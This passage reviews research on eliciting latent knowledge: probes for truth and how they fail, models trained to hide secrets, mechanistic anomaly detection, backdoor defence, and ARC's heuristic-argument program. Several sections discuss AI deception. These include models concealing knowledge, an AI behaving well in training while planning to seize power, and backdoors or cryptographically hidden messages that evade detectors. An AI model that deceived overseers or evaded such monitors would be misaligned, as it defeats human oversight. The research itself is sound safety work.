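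Write p⁺ for the probability of the "yes" statement and p⁻ for that of the "no" statement. For each pair, training makes the following loss as small as possible:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, but then the second term would be 0.25. The loss is zero only when one statement gets probability 1 and the other gets 0.

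Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the sets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to induce more mistakes. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the models were not misled, so the evidence that a probe can stay accurate when a model gives false answers came mainly from UnifiedQA.

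A year later, Farquhar, the contest winner Varma and colleagues at Google showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the method need not find truth. They took an arbitrary yes-or-no feature h of a question, with value 1 or 0, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also 0. The loss is therefore zero for every such feature, whether or not it tracks truth.

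They confirmed this in an experiment with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect the random word instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned what Alice thought of the film. This is very close to ARC's original worry, because the model represented both the truth and a person's opinion, and training on consistency alone picked out the opinion.

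A later experiment that used some correct labels had better results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 "quirky" models from 12 sets of questions and eight base models. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", where the model's own answers were wrong.

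They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average. The best score on Alice's hard questions was 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, and by the researchers' calculation it recovered 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the figure was 89%. The method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on everything.

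Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags answers that a network reaches in an unusual way. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These results give some support to the optimists, since training on easy questions is the first strategy that ARC rejected, and in these models it mostly led to the truth instead of to whatever the model would say. But the choice of layer mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's false answers. The models were also small by present standards. The questions concerned things like sums and capital cities, about which people and models share the same concepts, so the experiments did not test whether an ontology mismatch would cause problems.

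### Models with secrets

More recent experiments train a model to conceal information and then try to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

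In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, with Marks among the senior researchers, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective technique, the investigators wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue, which often revealed the secret without their having to look inside the model.

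This success makes it harder to judge methods that examine a model's internals. *Pando* (2026) points out that when clever questioning is enough to extract a secret, a test cannot show what the internal evidence added. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant the hidden behaviour with a short burst of extra training, so methods that detect it may not detect secrets that arise naturally. *Seamless Deception* (2026) found that larger models conceal knowledge better, so questioning may become less reliable as models grow. It recommends giving auditors access to the models' weights.

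Other researchers have looked for ways to make the model itself reveal more of what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives the model an additional persona that can access and report on the model's internal states. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a test from criminal investigations, in which a suspect may react to a detail that only the culprit would recognise. Applied to a model's internal activity, the test can distinguish an answer the model is hiding from one it never knew. It works on models not trained to evade it, whereas ARC's worst case includes a reporter that passes any test its developers use in training.

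*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closest to an idea from the 2022 contest. It trains a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model each evaluator's quality, and then asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC had already described how such a scheme could fail. The model may learn to predict what the people who made the data would have written for each level of quality. The data includes no judgements by an ideal evaluator, so training doesn't determine what the model will do when asked for one. ARC's counterexample shows that this failure is possible, but finding out how common it is requires experiments.

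### A proof that feedback on behaviour is not enough

In June 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) finally gave the problem a precise mathematical treatment. Two of the five people who wrote it listed themselves as independent researchers. The paper uses the example of an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers ask it whether the sun is shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they can reward only answers that agree with their own best guess.

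The paper defines an honest answer as the value most probable according to the AI's own model of the world, given what it has observed. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator would think most probable. Suppose the evaluator is right about everything in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training may then produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

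ARC had made essentially the same argument informally in 2021. The proof extends it to any evaluator, human or not, and spells out the assumptions. It also has the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty remains even without an ontology mismatch. But the theorem shows only that a dishonest system *may* result, not how likely that is. Mallen and colleagues' probes suggest that the honest outcome can be more common, at least for small models and familiar questions.

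The theorem also does not cover methods that examine how a system reaches its answers. ARC had been exploring such methods since the 2021 report, and its next attempt used heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates of how a network will behave. That work has not solved the worst-case problem either.

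## What are heuristic arguments, and how far did ARC get with them by early 2025?

A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a specific relation between them. ARC wanted to use such arguments to explain why a neural network gives a particular output, so that a computer could tell an honest report from one that only looks right. Existing methods seemed unlikely to be enough. Interpretability researchers look for explanations people can understand, but a large network may not work in a way people can follow. Formal verification requires a proof, which may be out of reach even for simple facts about small networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) instead proposed explanations that a computer can check but later discoveries can overturn.

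### Counting twin primes without a proof

If nobody knows how two quantities X and Y are related, the natural guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. For two events, it means estimating the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, and Terence Tao stated the rule in almost the same form in 2012. Christiano and colleagues wanted to give this kind of reasoning exact rules, as logic does for proofs.

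Their main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about 1 in 14. Adding up these probabilities closely estimates how many primes there are, as a graph in the American Mathematical Society's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* shows for numbers up to 10,000. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below one million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

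This estimate leaves out divisibility. Half of all numbers are odd, so independence gives a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that x and x + 2 are both odd. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so the true probability is 1/2, twice as high. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. Independence gives a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3, but the true probability is 1/3, three quarters as high. Each odd prime p multiplies the estimate by p(p − 2)/(p − 1)². Together, the corrections multiply it by 2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × …, or about 1.32, which raises it to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, according to a book chapter from the National Academies, so the corrected estimate is about 1% too high.

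An overlooked relation can also make an estimate completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts thousands of prime pairs x and x + 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) gives another example, in which a simple argument of this kind implies that infinitely many numbers of the form 3ⁿ − 1 are prime, although only one is.

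A harder case is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Assuming independence, one expects about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many in all, but there are none. This is because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0, which shows that such estimates allow for bad luck but not for relations that nobody has noticed.

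Christiano and colleagues still think the method works remarkably often. They sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

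A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always outputs a number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which is its best guess at the value of X. It takes a set because any one argument may be incomplete. With no arguments, it outputs a default guess.

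Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a constant c is c |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments accompany it |
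| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates |

They knew of no estimator with all six. They also did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, since a valid argument can move it further away. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone can therefore usually push the estimate away from the truth by choosing which valid arguments to present. For some quantities, even a debate between two opponents who each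 pick arguments for their own side ends at the wrong answer.

Running a circuit on a thousand random inputs also gives an estimate of how often it outputs 1. This estimate would often be more trustworthy than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked relation can spoil it. But sampling works just as well on a deliberately scrambled circuit, so it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. It is also useless for very rare events, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. ARC therefore wanted to estimate a circuit's behaviour from its structure.

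### Averages and covariances in a small circuit

The simplest such estimator treats every step of a calculation as independent of the others. Christiano and colleagues try it on a small circuit whose three inputs are each 0 or 1 at random. It estimates that two of the gates each output 1 with probability 3/8. The final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of those two does, so the estimated probability that it outputs 1 is (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree.

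A better estimator keeps track of how the results of different steps vary together. For example, suppose a circuit has two independent random inputs, z₁ and z₂, each following the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1). The circuit adds them, separately adds 1 to z₂, and multiplies the two results to get (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

*Mean propagation* passes only averages forward. The mean of z₁ + z₂ is 0 and the mean of 1 + z₂ is 1, so the estimate for the product is 0 × 1 = 0.

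*Covariance propagation* also passes forward the covariance of each pair of values. Both factors contain z₂, whose variance is 1, so their covariance is 1. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is exact, because the product expands to z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², where the first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1.

In longer calculations, covariance propagation becomes a guess. The covariance between a product and another value depends on how that value and the product's two factors vary together, and the method treats all three as if they followed a joint bell curve. It also takes much more computation, since a circuit with n gates has about n² pairs. A heuristic argument can reduce this work by listing the pairs that matter, and the estimator then sets every other covariance to zero.

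Setting unknown covariances to zero can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z). Setting the unknown covariance to zero gives −1.2, but the average of a square cannot be negative. A more sensible guess for the covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42.

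Christiano and colleagues could repair covariances in this way, but they had no efficient way to repair relations among many variables at once. Their more general method, cumulant propagation, therefore had every property in the table except respect for proofs. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would throw away the information behind it and violate linearity. They made finding a better algorithm their top priority for this part of the work. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) has a chapter on how linearity and respect for proofs apply to circuits of logic gates.

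### Explaining why the diamond looks safe

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano applied the idea to the diamond in the vault. Developers collect many situations in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is. They then find an explanation of how the network's weights lead it to predict those pictures. When the network predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, they treat the prediction as suspect. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

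For example, the usual explanation might be that the camera keeps picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms has not been stable, so the explanation fails. Nobody has to understand the explanation or find the network's own concept of a diamond. Christiano hoped the same check would catch an AI that behaved well in training only because it was waiting for a chance to rebel.

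A real network would have many reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, and developers could not label each one as good or bad. ARC proposed choosing a small number ε larger than the share of training cases in which something was wrong. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking pictures might then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

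Suppose that in training, nobody tries to steal the diamond in 95% of cases, a defence stops the robber in 4.8%, and someone fools the camera in 0.2%. Let ε be 1%. An explanation that leaves out the fooled camera still accounts for 99.8% of the cases, so the detector flags any new case that depends on fooling the camera. An explanation that leaves out the defence accounts for only 95.2%, which is too little, so the detector accepts successful defences. But if defences had made up only 0.5% of the training cases, the detector would flag them too, and would treat an AI that found a clever new way to stop a robber the same as one that tampered with the camera.

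Christiano considered this problem severe and suggested using more than one sensor. When the diamond is there, the camera and the pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings for the same reason, but a robber has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could look for a common cause of the two readings. ARC set this idea aside until it had a specific kind of explanation to test it on.

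At this stage ARC divided its research about equally between defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible. But if everything else worked, eliciting latent knowledge would become a purely algorithmic problem, which he would consider an exciting contribution.

### Outside tests of anomaly detection

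ARC encouraged other researchers to start with backdoors, which are hidden instructions that make a network misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Backdoors are easy to create even in very small models, and researchers can easily check whether a detector has caught one.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, instead used "quirky" models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which are reliable for Alice and unreliable for Bob. The first results were encouraging. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that a simple detector told the two kinds of answer apart with an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on datasets where the models had learned the quirk strongly.

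The success did not carry over well to another model. The first tests used Mistral 7B, and EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found much worse detection on tasks other than arithmetic when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. Llama still behaved differently for Bob, though somewhat less so. The distance between the model's average internal activity for Alice and for Bob predicted the detector's performance well, and that distance was smaller in Llama.

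The group also developed new detectors that try to trace which internal parts of the model contribute to an answer. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none consistently outperformed methods that only look for unusual patterns of activity. Detection improved when the researchers judged whole batches of inputs together. They also found it fairly easy to spot images altered to fool a classifier, but did not test whether an attacker could adapt to avoid detection.

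These experiments could not test ARC's plan directly, because ARC had no algorithm that produced the explanations the plan required. They show that a detector can score highly without recognising a different reason. If Alice's and Bob's questions leave the model in clearly different states, the detector only has to measure the distance between those states. A capable AI trying to deceive its developers might not produce such clearly different states.

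### ARC's papers from 2024 and early 2025

ARC published little on heuristic arguments in 2023. Its researchers released three papers in the autumn of 2024 and a conjecture in February 2025.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator gives 10 for some quantity but also estimates that this answer is 3 too low, it should have given 13. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the argument π, the principle requires that G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

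ARC's researchers also proposed a stronger version, named after a standard law of probability. If an estimator has only some of the available arguments and estimates what its answer would be with all of them, that estimate should equal its present answer. If the estimate is higher, the estimator should raise its answer now. Because it is hard to check whether an estimator obeys this rule, the researchers also considered requiring its average error to be zero over a family of expressions. They ran into obstacles in both problems on which they tried this. The paper made the goal more precise but did not supply an estimator that met it.

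A second 2024 paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treats backdoors as a game. An attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that with unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend mainly on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the possible functions are. With realistic computing power, the defender can win whenever the functions are easy to learn from examples.

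Decision trees show that defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, then gives an answer. If each question concerns a different random bit, only about one input in a million follows any particular path of 20 questions. An attacker who wants to change the answer for the trigger and almost nothing else usually has to put the trigger at the end of a very long path. In a tree of moderate size, few ordinary inputs follow a path that long, so the defender can flag any input that does.

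The paper's result for general circuits was negative, because under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender can recognise the trigger. University researchers had already shown how to plant backdoors that nobody can efficiently find by examining a network. If a neural network's workings can be hidden as well as such a circuit's, no detector that sees only the finished network will always succeed. It is therefore important for ARC's plan that the explanation develops alongside the network during training.

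Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton wrote the third paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with one, two or four layers. For eight kinds of random input, they tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular unlikely word or word fragment next. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which an output with a probability of one in ten million has less than a 1% chance of appearing.

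Some of their methods used the network's internal activity. One split the activity just before the output into two parts and presumed that the parts were independent. It could then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The competing approach, importance sampling, largely treats the network as a black box. It searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

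Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was the more accurate. This was awkward for ARC, because the method that modelled the inside of the network was less accurate than one that mostly searched from the outside. However, importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the bad behaviour, which is a weakness for safety because a deceptive model might respond only to a signal that nobody else can produce.

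### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan also depended on there being an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In a real case, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leave a remainder of 3 more often than 1 when divided by 4, and later mathematicians found a heuristic explanation.

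The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which each possible output comes from exactly one input. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, running in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), such that:

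- for every circuit C with property P(C), there is a piece of advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts C and π;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V does not accept C with any advice at all.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. If n is 10, then 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. Each has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. Under the presumption of independence, the probability of finding none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. If P(C) holds anyway, the advice π gives the reason.

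V does not have to be a proof checker, because it may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If every circuit with the property had a short proof of it, the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that some of these circuits lack short proofs, which would prove that P ≠ NP and settle one of the most famous open questions in computer science. The conjecture is precise, but this makes it very hard to refute outright.

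ARC also looked at simpler problems, such as counting triangles in a graph, where a similar principle could be proved. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the proof to other polygons and to permanents, which are sums over the ways of choosing one number from each row and column of a grid. Hilton recalls that ARC then decided these problems were not rich enough to be interesting. Some outsiders doubted the general principle. In the personal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover argued that it should hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not for all circuits.

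Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a short explanation exists. ARC also needs a way to find that explanation at a cost developers would be willing to pay.

### Which facts need an explanation?

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he no longer believed the plan would work, and then published a detailed account of its obstacles with ARC's support. He put the chance of full success at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

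Matolcsi worried most about how to handle facts that have no explanation inside the network. If a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", the cause lies in history and the training data, so anyone explaining the network has to accept this as a plain fact. But they must not do the same with "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", because a deceptive plan could lie behind that. Matolcsi knew of no rule for separating the two kinds of fact.

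ARC had hoped that a limited computing budget would make the search explain the most important things first. Matolcsi replied with the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the network that could produce deception. If the search may explain only what the model understands, someone has to define what a network understands. That is harder when a model uses a search engine or hires people, because its success then depends on facts outside its weights.

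Matolcsi had similar doubts about anomaly detection. An AI that plans to seize power may behave well in training and attack later, both times because it serves the plan. In one sense its reason hasn't changed, so the attack may not register as an anomaly. ARC had another idea for recognising tampered sensors, which was to remove parts of the AI's plan and see whether the sensors start to disagree. If the AI is honestly defending the diamond, removing half its plan may let the diamond be stolen, but all the cameras will show that it has gone. If the plan is to deceive the cameras, the remaining half may fool one and not another. Matolcsi pointed out that a robber might also attack the cameras. Removing half of an honest AI's defences would then leave some cameras fooled and others not, as if the AI itself had tampered with them. ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.

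He also questioned the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC could find no simple heuristic reason for it. The principle therefore committed ARC to believing that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

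A colleague at ARC agreed that false alarms and unexplained facts were among the most serious problems. He first defended a more modest aim, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. He thought this would be useful for something even if the larger plan failed. He later conceded that any realistic use in alignment would also have to deal with facts learned from data, but he still thought this would be easier to study once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

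In 2026, ARC gave a bolder answer to Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line. It now aims to explain everything that follows from the network's own calculations, and to accept only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would rule out assuming the second. ARC also no longer expects to decide which details deserve an explanation. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, should describe the structure the network has learned, and the estimator can work out unimportant details by calculating for longer. This makes the explanation more ambitious, and ARC had not yet shown that it could find one for a large trained network.

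### Vaintrob's change of mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and left convinced that the whole idea of heuristic arguments was mistaken. Arguments about primes use both statistics and logic, but he thought this was no more evidence for a theory uniting the two than DNA is evidence for a theory uniting chemistry and information.

Vaintrob withdrew that objection in *steelmanning heuristic arguments* after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose a circuit never outputs five zeros. The reason may be statistical. For example, the last output bit may depend on only three of the inputs and happen to be 1 for all eight of their combinations. The reason may also be logical, if the circuit checks cases of a true theorem. A complete theory of why circuits behave surprisingly would have to cover both kinds of reason, so Vaintrob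 now thought ARC had found an interesting gap.

He kept several other objections, including one based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements have no proof. He therefore expected that some surprising behaviour would never have an explanation. Christiano and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They proved that no estimator can become fully confident of every true statement, but they asked only that a true statement never end up with a probability of zero, and they knew of no similar proof that this was impossible.

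Vaintrob's objection from cryptography is harder to answer. A circuit can have a property for a reason that nobody can discover without a secret key. The no-coincidence conjecture allows for this, since the key can be part of the advice, but a developer checking a deceptive AI would still need to obtain the key. Vaintrob therefore expected heuristic arguments to be of little use against a model that hides messages with cryptography.

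He also called twin primes a red herring, because the deep theorems about them are unlike the simple mixture of statistics and logic that ARC needs for networks. Above all, he thought ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to justify the approach. He recommended spending less time on universal questions of logic and more on particular systems, and believed ARC was already moving that way.

By late 2024, much of ARC's daily work concerned small networks with exactly defined tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its researchers tried to calculate from a network's weights how often it would be right, then ran the network to check their answer. Matolcsi said he would be very impressed by one method that could explain several networks doing different tasks.

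Outsiders had little chance to judge this work as it happened. Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of the plan soon after he joined, but kept putting them off because he could not describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He believes this is a large part of why ARC explained so little in public. ARC later said that it had also lacked a benchmark for its own progress in this period. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the accounts by Hilton and Matolcsi leave out much of what ARC now considers central, because its work sped up only after they were published.

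## What has ARC found since it began testing its methods against random sampling?

ARC had worked on heuristic arguments for about three years without an agreed standard for a good enough estimate. In 2025 it adopted a clear pass-or-fail test. Its researchers would estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, then compare that estimate with one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC has since beaten random sampling on several problems with random weights, but not yet on fully trained networks.

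### Why ARC chose this test

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) motivates the test with a simple plan for preventing catastrophes. Developers build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then search for the kinds of input most likely to lead to a catastrophe, and train the model to make one less likely on those inputs. The detector might mislabel the outputs of a model more capable than itself, a problem ARC hopes to solve separately. The developers also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe repeatedly, although catastrophes may be too rare to appear in any sample they have the compute to draw.

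Suppose someone discovers that the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that the conditions are independent on these inputs, and that each has a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring the conditions separately would take about a million runs each, or 3 million in total. But this works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

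As in its earlier work, ARC wants an algorithm, not a person, to read the explanation of a network's structure and calculate the estimate from it.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a suitable explanation always makes this possible. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a second input called the context. The principle says that for every network design M there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, they satisfy three conditions:

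- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time needed to run the network once.
- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is small: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G is mechanistic.

The bounds on G's time and error match those of random sampling. The average of N independent runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so 1/ε² runs bring it down to ε² times the variance. If ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as their average.

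ARC's first version of the principle had no context c, so the explanation could include the network's average output for G to copy. With a context, the network has a different average for each value of c, and a short explanation cannot list them all. An estimator that does well on random contexts therefore has to use more general information about how the network works.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. ARC applies the same rule to a network's parts, so the estimator must not conclude that two neurons usually rise and fall together from the fact that they do on 100 samples. It may use random numbers to decide which cases to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the others.

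For example, suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. When tested on 100 inputs, it outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the cases it has seen, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It gives a higher estimate only if it receives an explanation of why the network also outputs 1 on other inputs. The estimate of 0.0001 is far too low if the network always outputs 1, but with the same caution, developers would not trust a deceptive model just because it had passed 100 tests.

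ARC can't yet say precisely what "mechanistic" means in the principle's third condition. This is a serious gap because ordinary sampling already meets the time and error bounds, so only the third condition makes the principle interesting. ARC says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Outsiders can check the speed and accuracy of any particular algorithm, but nobody can prove or refute the whole principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

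ARC's main argument for the principle resembles its no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and an average output of 0.49, but a simple heuristic argument gives 0.5. With so many inputs, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can describe the overlap. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and it happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then needs to specify only which bits matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases. Random sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to detect the difference between 0.49 and 0.5.

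Structure doesn't always help this much. If the estimator in the second example had time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases, it would do only somewhat better than sampling. ARC therefore conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Finding the explanation during training

Because developers would also have to find the explanation, ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm T turns a string of random bits s into weights, θ = T(s). ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same bits into an explanation, π = E(s), in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The error bound then applies on average over s as well as over contexts.

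E would run alongside training and update the explanation each time the weights changed. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. Running E during training may also be the only way to get the explanation, because a finished network's workings could be as hard to recover as those of the scrambled circuits in ARC's 2024 backdoor paper.

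This version doesn't require G to check that the explanation is true. Suppose T tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. An observer of the search knows that the result is a fluke but may have no short proof of it, so G has to rely on E's explanation without verifying it. That is acceptable if E is a fixed algorithm that the developers have analysed, but the guarantee depends on E having had access to everything that influenced the weights.

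### Random half-spaces

ARC's first success was with a geometry problem. Given k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that another random direction x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. Each vᵢ defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the centre of a sphere, so this is the probability that x lies in all k half-spaces.

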